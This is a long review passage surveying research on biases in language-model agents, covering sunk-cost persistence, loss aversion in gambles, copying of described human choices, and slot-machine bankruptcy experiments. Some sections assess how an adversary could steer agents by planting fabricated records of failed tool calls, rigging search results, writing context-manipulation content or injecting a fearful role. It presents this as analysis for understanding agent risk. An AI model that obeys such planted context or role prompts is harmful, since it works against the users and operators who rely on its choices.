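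A partly filled net takes less work to finish, so the researchers calculate the advantage of abandoning it at each point. The *indifference point* is the advantage at which a player is equally likely to abandon the net or continue. It is 0 for a perfect player and positive for one who persists too long.

People's average score was 3.17. Qwen3 32B (2.67) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.49) did not differ significantly from people, while GPT-5 persisted longer (4.55). Centaur switched too readily and scored −1.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed animals once in each of ten runs and never in the other thirty, which was too rarely for the researchers to calculate a score.

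A model can get a humanlike score for different reasons than people do. Qwen3 32B filled fewer nets than people (34.1 on average, compared with 38.6) and made worse choices after it switched, so its score may reflect generally poor play. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people on all three measures, but the human data were public and could have been in its training data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour looks more like repetition than reluctance to waste partial progress. In the study's main task, a game of brewing potions from ingredients, it chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, although it brewed its chosen potion correctly in only 7% of rounds. It could have been trying again to learn the recipe. But each potion had one fixed recipe, so repeating the same failed ingredients could not help, and GPT-5.4, which played through a web page as people had, tended to repeat the same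 ingredients whether or not they had worked.

### What it would take to plant a failed record

To reproduce the main experiment, an adversary would have to write into the part of the context that holds the agent's own tool calls. The owner of a web page normally can't do this, because the page's text arrives as the result of a call. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) distinguishes attacks that alter an agent's stored history from those that place instructions in a prompt. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) studies attackers who can only add content to a web agent's stored context, and whose aims include inserting advertisements, leaking private data and replacing the agent's goal. Someone with that access could pursue such aims directly, and would seldom have a reason to plant ten fruitless searches instead.

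A record of failed work has one advantage for an attacker because it can be accurate. The results in Xiao and Yu's dead ends were genuine, so checking them for false statements would reveal nothing wrong.

Shared notes are easier for an outsider to influence. If one agent hands its work to another, anyone who influences the first agent's searches can also influence what the second one reads. The ownership test suggests that the second agent would not discount the notes just because another agent wrote them, although several models probably switched every time after reading such a summary.

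The company that runs a search tool could rig early results, as Xiao and Yu did. But most agents that then received normal results changed course, so the company would have to keep rigging the results. The agent would then stay on the dead end because the company was withholding the right documents, which would work just as well on an unbiased searcher.

The benefit also depends on what the adversary wants. An agent that stops early and settles for Meridian Analytics helps a competitor that wants the user to get a wrong answer, but not a company that charges for each search, because the agent makes fewer calls. Xiao and Yu measured whether agents changed direction, and an agent can fail to change direction by working too long or by stopping too soon.

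## Choices between gambles and the measurement of loss aversion

Researchers can use coin flips to measure fairly precisely how much more a loss counts than an equal gain, because the right choice is easy to calculate. Bias is harder to measure in a search agent that keeps following a dead end, because nobody can say exactly when an unbiased agent should have given up. In most recent tests, language models weighed losses and equal gains about equally, especially when they could reason before answering. But two older models chose differently after reading how other people had chosen, and an outsider could put that kind of information on a web page.

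### From accepted and refused bets to λ

Most of these measurements use the value function that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students' choices, in which a gain of x dollars is worth x^α and a loss of x dollars is worth −λx^β. The function is part of prospect theory, their 1979 account of risky choice. The theory also has a weighting function, w(p), to account for people treating some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are.

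A coin flip simplifies all this. Winning and losing are equally likely, so both get the same weight. If the exponents are equal too, a chooser accepts an even chance of winning G or losing L when

w(0.5) × G^α > w(0.5) × λ × L^α

The weights cancel, leaving λ < (G/L)^α. For small amounts, researchers often set α to 1. Accepting a bet then shows that λ is below G/L, and refusing it shows that λ is above it.

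Suppose an agent can always win $6, while the possible loss grows from one bet to the next. It accepts a possible loss of $4 and refuses one of $5. The acceptance puts λ below 6/4 = 1.5, and the refusal puts it above 6/5 = 1.2. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, take the midpoint:

λ = (6/5 + 6/4) / 2 = 1.35

With an exponent of 0.88, the figure Tversky and Kahneman found for people, the same two answers give about 1.30, so the curve makes little difference here.

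The size of the steps matters more. A neutral agent accepts a $5 loss, but has no reason to prefer either answer when the loss equals the $6 gain. If it refuses that even bet, its λ is (6/6 + 6/5) / 2 = 1.10. If it accepts the even bet and refuses a $7 loss, its λ is (6/7 + 6/6) / 2 = 0.93. An average λ between 0.93 and 1.10 is therefore compatible with no bias.

The method also fails when an agent gives the same answer to every bet. An agent that always refuses may have a very high λ, or it may refuse to gamble regardless of the amounts involved.

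### An early survey

The 2024 survey by Malberg and colleagues included loss aversion among its 30 biases. On a scale from −1 to 1, the 20 models averaged 0.33, ranging from about 0 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.73 for WizardLM-2 8x22B. The scores measure how consistently a model preferred a sure gain to an even chance of winning a multiple of that gain or losing the same amount, so they are not values of λ.

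The test has a flaw. Suppose the sure gain is $100 and the gamble wins $250 or loses $100. The gamble's average payoff is

0.5 × $250 − 0.5 × $100 = $75

The gamble pays better on average only when the multiple is above 3, but the design allowed any multiple above 2. Below 3, an unbiased chooser would take the sure $100 and be counted as loss-averse. Even above 3, a model might take the sure gain because it prefers certainty, not because it is loss-averse. Later studies can separate loss aversion from a preference for certainty because they also include gambles with no possible loss. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the survey is now mainly of historical interest.

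### What recent models choose

Estimates of λ vary widely when models have to answer by intuition. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 35 pairs of lotteries that economists had designed for people, and put each pair to each model 256 times. They then fitted λ, the exponent and the probability weighting to the choices. They considered a result reliable if the fitted formula predicted the choices closely enough and clearly better than guessing.

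| Model | λ | Reliable by their criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.01 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.01 | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.21 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.50 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 1.91 | No |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.00 | Yes |

People had scored 2.63 on the same lotteries. A λ of 0.01 would mean that losses hardly counted, and Wang and colleagues attribute both estimates of 0.01 to irregular choices. The 4.00 for GPT-5 mini is suspiciously round, so it may be the highest value the search allowed. That leaves 0.57, 1.21 and 1.50 as the believable estimates.

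Wang and colleagues wanted the quick answers that people give in such experiments, so they switched off reasoning in the open models and told the other two models not to calculate expected values. An agent comparing insurance policies would normally have neither restriction.

They also replaced the percentages with phrases such as "highly likely". To see how a model interpreted a phrase, they had it choose between a stated percentage chance of a prize and a "highly likely" chance, and looked for the percentage at which it chose each option half the time. Even when the phrases matched the original percentages by this measure, λ shifted considerably in most models. Web pages often describe risks in words, so a λ measured with percentages may not apply to an agent reading those pages.

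Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared reasoning models, which have extra training in working through problems, with conversational models. They gave 20 models and 360 people three pairs of risky options in many versions. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro closely matched the rule of always taking the option with the higher average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models. It was only 0.14 for people, probably because the researchers had picked options on which people tend to depart from this rule.

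The conversational models often changed their choice when the options appeared in a different order, or when the same problem concerned losses instead of gains. People changed theirs much less often. These models are therefore easy to sway, but they don't respond to losses in the same way people do.

Ge and colleagues had trouble estimating λ because some of their problems involved only losses. In such a problem, λ multiplies the value of both options. Their formula also multiplies λ by a number for how consistently the chooser picks the better option, so a λ of 2 with a consistency of 5 predicts the same choices as a λ of 1 with a consistency of 10. For several reasoning models, the fitted λ was 1,000, the maximum allowed.

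They therefore estimated consistency separately for losses and gains and divided the estimate for losses by the estimate for gains. A ratio above 1 suggests more sensitivity to losses. The ratio was 0.80 for GPT-5.1, 0.85 for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For people it was close to zero because they chose almost at random between losses. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of loss aversion as psychologists usually understand it.

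Agents often have a record of past outcomes instead of stated odds. When Ge and colleagues showed models such records, with 20 or 100 outcomes, the leading reasoning models still chose mostly by average payoff. The conversational models did so less than they had with stated odds, and the ratio rose from 1.1 to 4.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 1.6 to 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ge and colleagues warn against reading much into individual fitted numbers, but a test that only states the odds could miss a sensitivity to losses in these models.

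A simpler design avoids the problem with λ. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered models coin flips with every combination of gains and losses from $5 to $14. They estimated how much an extra dollar of possible gain raised the chance of acceptance and how much an extra dollar of possible loss lowered it, then divided the second effect by the first to get λ. Two small Qwen3 models had a λ of about 1 when they reasoned before answering. Without reasoning, several models gave nonsensical results, such as accepting a bet more often when the possible loss was larger.

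The same researchers asked models for the lowest price at which they would sell an object they owned, such as a coffee mug, and the highest price they would pay for one. People usually ask more than they would pay, and a common explanation is that giving something up feels like a loss. All the models asked less than they would pay. Qwen3 4B asked for more when the scenario described the mug as a gift that someone wanted to buy than when it described the model as wanting to get rid of the mug, but still less than it would have paid. Tak and colleagues suspect that models trained to be helpful aim for a fair price instead of their own advantage.

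*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurement, in which nine models chose between coin flips and sure amounts, with stakes up to £12. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. Five of the models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it paid better on average and at most 10% of the time when it paid worse. More detailed estimates were 1.005 to 1.04 for GPT-5 nano and 1.07 to 1.28 for Kimi K2.5, depending on how the gambles were presented. These values are statistically distinguishable from 1, but they would rarely change a decision.

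Marks and Vollberg compare their results with two estimates of λ for people: Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 and the average of 1.96 from the meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues. But Yechiam and Zeif reanalysed the data behind that meta-analysis and got only 1.07 for gambles with equal-sized gains and losses, presented in no particular order. If they are right, a model with a λ near 1 may be choosing much as people do.

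If an agent's λ is near 1, an adversary who threatens it with the loss of $10 should have no more influence than one who offers it $10. The gambles don't show whether loss wording in a product description sways a shopping agent, but other researchers have tested that directly. Each gamble was also presented on its own, so the results can't show whether a model bets more after losing.

### Ratings that do not match the choices

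Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). When asked about one outcome at a time, eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, and the ninth did so for amounts above about £2. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50, but losses of the same size at only about −26. People in the same task rate gains and losses about equally.

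The difference mostly disappeared when the models rated all the outcomes in one prompt. GPT-5 nano then rated gains and losses alike, while Kimi K2.5 rated losses slightly more strongly. The ratings also rose almost in proportion to the amount of money, whereas models asked about a single outcome often rated even small amounts strongly. A version about stock prices gave similar results.

The models' choices resembled the side-by-side ratings more than the isolated ones, which makes sense because a choice always involves a comparison. The ratings did not reliably predict choices better than the amounts of money did. Asking a model how bad a loss would feel is therefore a poor way to tell whether the threat of that loss would change its behaviour.

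### Fear on request

Tak and colleagues repeated their coin-flip bets after telling the models to act as a frightened human. The prompt described feelings such as being unsafe and expecting the worst. The Qwen3 models refused nearly every bet, including ones that could win $14 or lose only $5.

It would be wrong to read universal refusal as strong loss aversion. With universal refusal, λ could be any number above 14/5 = 2.8. Loss aversion also cannot explain why the frightened Qwen3 4B almost always chose a sure amount over gambles with no possible loss, even when the gamble paid better on average.

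The models' written reasoning suggests they were following an instruction. In one example, Qwen3 8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow. It began by noting that the user wanted it to pretend to be afraid, then tried to work out what a frightened person would choose. To put an agent in this state, a page would have to get it to accept the role, which would be a form of prompt injection.

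The researchers also induced fear without a prompt by altering the model's internal activity while it worked. Qwen3 4B's choices still depended on the stakes, but the possible gain had to be larger before it accepted any bet. This effect is closer to what fear does to people, but someone who controls only a web page can't alter a model's internal activity.

Many personas have no such effect. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, gave two small models 400 invented personas of different ages and genders. With Llama 3 8B, the average λ was 0.52 for male personas and 0.49 for female personas. With OLMo 2 7B, the averages were 1.03 and 1.04. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, which may have made the persona easier to ignore. None of the personas included an instruction to feel or show a particular emotion.

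### Reading about other people's choices

Yechiam and Tarabeih tested whether a description of what other people did, with no instruction or role to play, would still influence GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, two models from 2024. Each model read about an experiment in which people could accept or refuse six coin flips, where the possible gain was always $6 and the possible loss ranged from $2 to $7. The model then made its own choices on the same six bets.

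The researchers invented the experiment and wrote two versions of it. In the loss-averse version, half of the people accepted an even bet with a possible loss of $3, but 55% refused when the loss was $4 and 60% refused when it was $5. In the gain-seeking version, 65% accepted the bet with a $6 loss, and most people refused only when the loss was $7. The prompt described the experiment as either very large, with 10,583 people, or very small, with 43. The researchers ran each combination 100 times per model.

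| Experiment described | λ of GPT-4o | λ of Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-averse, 10,583 people | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Loss-averse, 43 people | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Gain-seeking, 10,583 people | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Gain-seeking, 43 people | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Both models followed the description. Qwen seems to have copied the majority bet by bet, since its average λs are almost exactly 1.75 and 0.93. Someone who accepts a $3 loss and refuses a $4 one has a λ of (6/4 + 6/3) / 2 = 1.75, and someone who accepts a $6 loss and refuses a $7 one has a λ of 0.93. GPT-4o's choices changed much less, mainly on the bet with a $5 loss.

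Only the loss-averse description made the models choose worse. Refusing to risk $4 to win $6 gives up $1 on average. A neutral agent could produce all the gain-seeking results, since the even bet loses nothing on average and the models usually refused the bet that loses money on average.

The size of the experiment made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih see this as a failure of statistical reasoning, because 43 people are weak evidence about people in general. That criticism would be fair if the models had been asked what most people prefer, but they were asked what they would choose themselves, and the experiment was irrelevant to that question at either size. A model would also ignore the sample size if it treated the description as a hint about the expected answer or repeated whatever choices it had just read.

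Another of their experiments also supports the idea of shallow copying. The models read about two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and learned that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, as anyone would, because the currencies were equally valuable. Yet when the models chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid in either currency, they were more willing to take the sure amount if it was in Tenits. The effect was about as strong as when the models read that people chose 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, giving up money for their favourite currency. However, the prompt encouraged the mistake by adding that people "tend to treat them differently".

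Copying became less common the more it reduced the expected payoff. Where people actually favoured one currency, 37.5% of the simulated participants followed them when doing so left the expected payoff unchanged, and 17% when doing so halved it.

In their last experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih replaced the invented results with the abstracts of real meta-analyses of human loss aversion. With no abstract, GPT-4o had a λ of 1.09, about what a neutral agent would score if it refused even bets. Its λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract by Brown and colleagues, which reports a λ of 1.96, and 1.04 after it read the one by Yechiam and Zeif, which reports 1.07. The full papers had a weaker effect, giving λs of 1.52 and 1.08, respectively.

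Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on human biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they told the models to answer "using only the information provided below". A model that must base its choice on a report that people weigh losses almost twice as heavily as gains might reasonably answer as those people would. The experiment shows that GPT-4o will adopt a bias from a text it has been told to rely on, but it doesn't show that such papers make models biased in ordinary use.

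The abstracts affected Qwen much less than GPT-4o. Qwen's λ was 1.17 after Brown and colleagues' abstract and 1.05 after Yechiam and Zeif's. But Qwen had followed the invented experiment more closely than GPT-4o did, so neither model was more suggestible in both tests. Perhaps Qwen copies specific choices it can match to its own, while GPT-4o responds more to a general statement about how people choose, but two models are too few to be sure.

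The effect may also depend on how the questions are asked. When GPT-4o answered all the bets at once instead of one by one, the description changed only its answer to the even bet, where either choice is reasonable. Comparing the bets may have made the better choices more obvious. Similarly, rating outcomes side by side removed most of the asymmetry that Marks and Vollberg found.

A description of other people's choices is easier for an outsider to supply than anything else tested here. A subscription service could state, perhaps truthfully, that most customers kept their plan when they learned that cancelling would forfeit their credits. But Yechiam and Tarabeih put their descriptions in the prompt, and an agent may give less weight to the same sentence on a seller's page. They also used models far older than the ones that now choose almost entirely by average payoff.

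### Pretraining and the prompt

Although a few sentences can change λ, *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) traces models' biases mainly to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the next stage, finetuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions and good answers.

To separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning, the researchers finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated every combination three times because chance also affects training. Then they scored the models on 32 biases, including loss aversion, and checked whether models with similar scores had the same pretraining or the same instruction data.

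Pretraining mattered more than instruction data. The researchers measured how well the models separated into groups, using a score that is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 when they grouped the models by pretraining, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had finetuned.

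Even 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped heavily. OLMo and T5 also differ in both internal design and training text, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. The evidence on loss aversion in particular is weak, because the questions came from the flawed test by Malberg and colleagues and the grouping reflects all 32 biases together.

This account is compatible with the mimicry experiment. Itzhak and colleagues asked the same questions of models with different training, while Yechiam and Tarabeih varied the text before the question without changing the models. Pretraining could both set a model's usual λ and make the model more likely to continue in line with choices it has just read. The two accounts would conflict only if pretraining fixed λ permanently, and it doesn't, since GPT-4o's λ shifted from 1.04 to 1.79 without any new training.

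Ge and colleagues compared two versions of Olmo 3 7B with the same pretraining, and their result is harder to reconcile with Itzhak's. The version trained to reason chose by average payoff and the conversational version did not, so later training can change risky choices a great deal. The results probably differ because Itzhak's experiment swapped one collection of general tasks and conversations for another. Such a swap may leave most biases in place, while long training in mathematical reasoning does not.

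Pretraining on human text does not necessarily produce human loss aversion either. Marks and Vollberg tested a version of Llama 3.1 405B that had only been pretrained. It rated a £5 gain at +41 and a £5 loss at −32, so it already weighted gains and losses unequally, but it gave more weight to the gain. They consider this result preliminary.

Researchers could test the two accounts together by giving the mimicry prompts to the models that Itzhak and colleagues trained. That would show whether pretraining also determines how readily a model copies the choices it reads about. Until then, an operator can't rely on a published λ for the underlying model and would have to test the agent with its own instructions and the kind of pages it will read.

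## Slot machines and the freedom to change the bet

The coin-flip experiments did not show how an agent bets after losing. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine on which players lose money on average, until the models stopped or ran out of money. Models that could change their bet every round went bankrupt far more often than models with a fixed bet. Their bankruptcy rate depended heavily on the prompt, and the experiments did not vary how predictable the rewards were.

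The word "addiction" in the title refers only to behaviour. Lee and colleagues looked for habits that clinicians use to diagnose problem gambling, such as raising bets to recover losses. They do not claim that a model feels a craving.

### A machine that keeps a tenth of every bet

The machine has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. A $10 bet therefore loses $1 on average:

0.3 × $30 − $10 = −$1

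Each game began with $100. A player who knew the odds and cared only about money would stop before the first bet.

Lee and colleagues combined two betting rules with 32 prompts. The fixed rule set every bet at $10, and the free rule let the model bet any whole-dollar amount from $5 to $100 that its balance covered. Every prompt described the game and offered the choice to bet or stop. The prompts differed in which of five additions they contained: a request to set a target, an instruction to maximize reward, a hint that a hidden pattern may exist, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games in each of the 64 resulting conditions.

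| Model | Bankrupt, fixed bets | Bankrupt, free bets | Average rounds, fixed | Average rounds, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

All six models date from 2024 or 2025. When they could change their bets, the average loss per game ranged from about $7 for GPT-4.1-mini to $60 for Llama.

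Bankruptcy rates were low under the fixed rule mostly because small bets use up money slowly. A player who bets $10 at a time needs at least ten losses to use up $100, and the average fixed game ended before the tenth round for every model. Under the free rule, a player can lose everything on one bet. Gemini's free games were shorter than its fixed ones for this reason, and about two-fifths of its bankruptcies came from a single large first bet. Loss chasing can't explain those bankruptcies, because the player had not yet lost anything.

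### What the loss-chasing index measures

To measure loss chasing, Lee and colleagues divide each bet by the balance at the time. After every loss they calculate how much this ratio rose in the next round, as a percentage of its previous value. They count any fall as zero and take the average.

Suppose a player bets $10 out of $100 and loses, which leaves $90. Another $10 bet raises the ratio from 0.10 to 0.111:

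(10/90 − 10/100) / (10/100) = 11%

A $20 bet raises it to 0.222:

(20/90 − 10/100) / (10/100) = 122%

The first player hasn't changed the bet, but the index is above zero because the balance has shrunk. The fixed rule shows how large this mechanical effect is. After a single loss, the ratio rose by an average of 10% with fixed bets and 58% with free ones. With free bets, it also rose by 28% after a single win.

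A player who ignores wins and losses can produce figures like these, which look like a stronger reaction to losing than to winning. For example, a player might start with $100 and flip a coin before each bet to choose between $10 and $20. If the first bet loses, the four equally likely pairs of first and second bets give rises of 122%, 11%, 25% and zero in the ratio of bet to balance, an average of about 40%. If the first bet wins, only a move from $10 to $20 raises the ratio, and the average rise is about 17%. The index therefore rises with any variation in bet size, and rises more after a loss. Comparing the models with a player who bets random amounts over the same range would show how much of the 58% is a response to losing.

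Extreme betting, the share of rounds in which the model stakes at least half its balance, is easier to interpret. It rose from almost zero with fixed bets to about 20% when the model could choose how much to bet.

Lee and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for phrases such as "win back" and "recover". In five of the six models, these phrases were more common when the model could change its bet. But a keyword search doesn't show whether the model endorses trying to win back losses. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4.1-mini mentions recovering losses faster and then warns that raising bets quickly could use up its funds.

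### Equal maximum bets

In the main experiment, the free rule gave models a choice and also let them bet up to ten times as much. To separate the effect of choice from that of larger bets, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum. One group had to stake the maximum every round, and the other could stake any amount up to it. They ran this test on GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with all five additions in the prompt.

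The models still went bankrupt more often when they could change the bet. The difference, averaged over the three models, was 7.3 percentage points with a $10 maximum, 37.3 with $30, 22.0 with $50 and 45.3 with $70.

Part of the difference arises because models are less likely to play when they have to make a large bet. GPT-4o-mini bet in only 36% of games when the stake was fixed at $70, but in every game when it could choose the amount, which averaged about $21.

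Gemini provides a cleaner comparison because it played every game under both rules at $70. With the fixed rule, it lasted 2.9 rounds on average and went bankrupt in 20% of games. With the free rule, it bet less per round but lasted 5.9 rounds, so it staked more in total, and it went bankrupt in 62% of games. The difference narrows if we count only bankruptcies that occurred by the time a game's bets totaled $200, to 18% with the fixed rule and 34% with the free rule.

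A further experiment with Llama 3.1 8B added one freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average bet | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $70 every round | 2% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model picks one stake up to $70 and keeps it | 5% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks a new stake up to $70 each round | 85% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks a new stake up to $100 each round | 80% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

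Nearly all of the increase came from being able to choose the stake more than once. Lee and colleagues conclude that this freedom matters because it lets the model chase its losses. Choosing the stake only once or raising the maximum to $100 made little difference.

The figures also fit a second explanation, in which the freedom to change the bet causes more bankruptcies by letting the model bet *less* and stay in the game. Under the fixed rule, a player who loses $70 and has $30 left stakes all of it on the next bet, but a player who can change the stake can carry on with $5 or $10. The condition with the most bankruptcies also had the lowest average bet. Small stakes alone aren't enough to cause many bankruptcies, since Llama went bankrupt in at most 15% of games at each of the four fixed stakes the researchers tried. Being able to fit the stake to a shrinking balance may be what matters.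 An experiment that let the model lower its bet but never raise it would help decide between the two explanations.

### How much depends on the prompt

In the equal-maximum test, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt under either rule when the prompt had no additions. With all five additions, free bets and a $70 maximum, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in 40% of games and GPT-4.1-mini in 56%. In the main experiment, the pooled bankruptcy rate for four models under the free rule rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59.0% with all five. Freedom to change the bet did little harm to some models until the prompt included reasons to play.

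The missing odds explain only a little of this. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that included both the payout and the chance of winning led to bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. The rates were still between 20% and 42%, although the model could have worked out from those two numbers that each bet loses a tenth of its value on average.

Spelling out the conclusion helped much more. When Lee and colleagues told five models that the game loses money on average and that stopping immediately gives the best expected result, the average difference between free and fixed bets fell from 22.0 points to 8.2. With free bets, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero. The two GPT models were already at zero. Llama still went bankrupt in 47% of games, down from 82%.

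This instruction states the answer, so a model can follow it without judging risk any better. Still, the results suggest that Gemini and Gemma had failed to reach that answer themselves, or had read the opening line, which said they were playing a slot machine at a casino, as a request to play. A simple instruction to maximize reward had no such benefit and was associated with more bankruptcies on the slot machine.

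Showing models a sample game in which another player bet either cautiously or with rising stakes usually had little effect. Among the three commercial models tested, only Gemini responded clearly, and only when free to choose its bets. It went bankrupt in 52% of games after the rising-stakes example and 21% after the cautious one. An arithmetic error made the rising-stakes player look somewhat more successful, which may explain part of the difference. In the coin-flip study by Yechiam and Tarabeih, GPT-4o and Qwen copied the choices they read about much more readily, but that study's prompt described what people chose on exactly the same bets.

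### Setting a target

Lee and colleagues tested targets more closely in an investment task. In each round, the model either left with its money or chose one of three gambles that lose money on average. For Llama and Gemma, the choices were a 50% chance of getting back 1.8 times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times or a 10% chance of 9 times, each with an average loss of 10%. Asking the model to set its own target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate across the six models, from about 19% to 36%. Telling the model to maximize reward made no difference in this task.

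The effect appeared mainly in the four commercial models. GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose from 5.9% to 33.2%, while Gemma's barely changed (10.6% to 10.9%). Many GPT replies hit a length limit before the final decision, so the scoring program used the last option they mentioned. Claude and Gemini gave complete replies, and their combined rate rose from 34.2% to 52.8% when the target was the only addition to the prompt.

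A target can make risky bets sensible even for an unbiased player. Take a player who has $100 at the slot machine and will accept nothing less than $200. One $50 bet has a 30% chance of reaching the target and otherwise leaves $50 to try again. Betting $10 at a time until the money reaches $200 or runs out succeeds only about 26% of the time, because the player makes many more bets, each of which loses money on average. In a losing game, a player with a fixed goal does better with a few large bets. So when the request for a target moved models towards the riskiest gamble, they may have been pursuing the goal competently, and the mistake was to adopt a goal that only a losing gamble could reach.

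That explanation does not account as easily for models raising their targets during play. Models raised explicitly stated targets in 25% to 37% of games with a request to set a target, and almost never in games without one. In one game GPT-4o-mini, with $200 in hand, aimed for at least $500. A clinician would worry about a person who kept raising their target. But the slot-machine prompt repeated the request every round, and if the investment prompt did too, a model that had reached its target may have named a higher one because it received the request again.

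An outsider controls only some of these conditions. The owner of a site that sells prize draws or advertising slots can let an agent choose a new amount each time and can hint at a pattern in past results, but the agent's operator or user usually sets its target. An operator who tells a purchasing agent to turn $100 into $200 may therefore cause more of the harm than the site does.

### Internal activity and bet size

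Lee and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama and Gemma just before each decision. A statistical model trained on this activity could predict how aggressively the two would bet, after accounting for the balance and the round. These correlations were weak, explaining less than a third of the variation at best and often under a tenth, and they do not show that the activity caused the betting.

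The steering test is stronger evidence. The researchers took the average activity in rounds with unusually bold bets, subtracted the average for cautious ones, and added the difference to each model's activity during play. Each model then staked a larger share of its balance. Removing that component lowered the share from 6.6% to 2.8% in Gemma and from 21.1% to 15.9% in Llama.

Adding the pattern that the statistical model used for prediction did not change the bets, and the paper concludes that the patterns that reveal risk differ from those that set the stake. However, a simpler version of the same predictor did shift the bets, so the first one may have failed because of how the researchers built it. The steering test shows that some internal activity affects bet size, but not that this activity represents a wish to recover losses.

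### Playing as a rich or a poor person

Dubedy (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, studied how an assigned economic identity affects gambling. GPT-4.1 played as a rich person with $10,000, a middle-income person with $500 or a poor person with $50, on machines that pay double the stake. It could choose its bets and play for up to 50 rounds.

The poor persona lasted 37.4 rounds on average, the middle-income one 7.8 and the rich one 1.1. Those figures include the round in which the model decided to stop, so the rich persona usually refused to play, making only 16 bets in 150 sessions. The poor persona's median was 50 rounds, so more than half of its sessions seem to have reached the 50-round limit.

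Dubedy connects this with prospect theory, in which people take more risks when they see themselves as losing. More simply, the model may just have followed its instructions, which were to preserve its wealth and avoid unnecessary risk as the rich persona, and to take calculated risks to improve its finances as the poor one. The starting balances also differed by a factor of 200. As with the vice-president's stock options in Barkett and colleagues' investment task, the experiment needs versions that change the identity and keep the goal the same.

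Playing for a long time wasn't always a mistake. One machine paid out half the time, so it cost nothing on average. On another, the chance of winning began at 40% and rose after each loss, which favoured patient players. Only the third, with a 35% chance of winning, was clearly a losing bet, costing players 30 cents per dollar bet on average.

In each round the model also chose a word for its emotional state, and these words often did not explain its bets. It almost always called itself cautious as the rich persona, which hardly played, but it also did so about 82% of the time as the middle-income persona, which usually played several rounds. As the poor persona on the losing machine, it reported feeling cautious and following a risk-seeking strategy in the same round 302 times. Dubedy suggests that the model decides first and then picks a fitting emotion. The model returned everything in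 one response, so the data can't establish that order, but they do give operators reason not to treat an agent's stated caution as a sign that it will stop spending. Marks and Vollberg found a similar gap between how models rated losses and how they bet.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published a version of the slot-machine experiment with 2026 models. They may do better, since models that reason before answering relied more on average payoff in the experiments by Tak and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues. A model that knew the slot machine's odds and always chose by average payoff would stop at once.

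The closest recent evidence comes from long tasks in which models choose their own stakes. In *KellyBench* (2026), models built forecasts and bet on sports matches. Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in three of five runs. GPT-5.4 mostly staked a fixed 4% to 8% of its money, and Claude Opus 4.6 used a formula to set stakes based on its expected advantage, then reduced them for safety. Kimi K2.5 once bet 98% of its money by accident, so a model can come close to ruin without any gambling bias.

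*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had models run a simulated online shop. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each went bankrupt in two of five runs, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 never did. A shop or a sports bet can make money, so bankruptcy may result from poor forecasts or bad luck. Neither benchmark compares fixed stakes with stakes the model chooses, so neither can show whether the freedom to change a bet still leads to worse results.

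### The missing test of variable rewards

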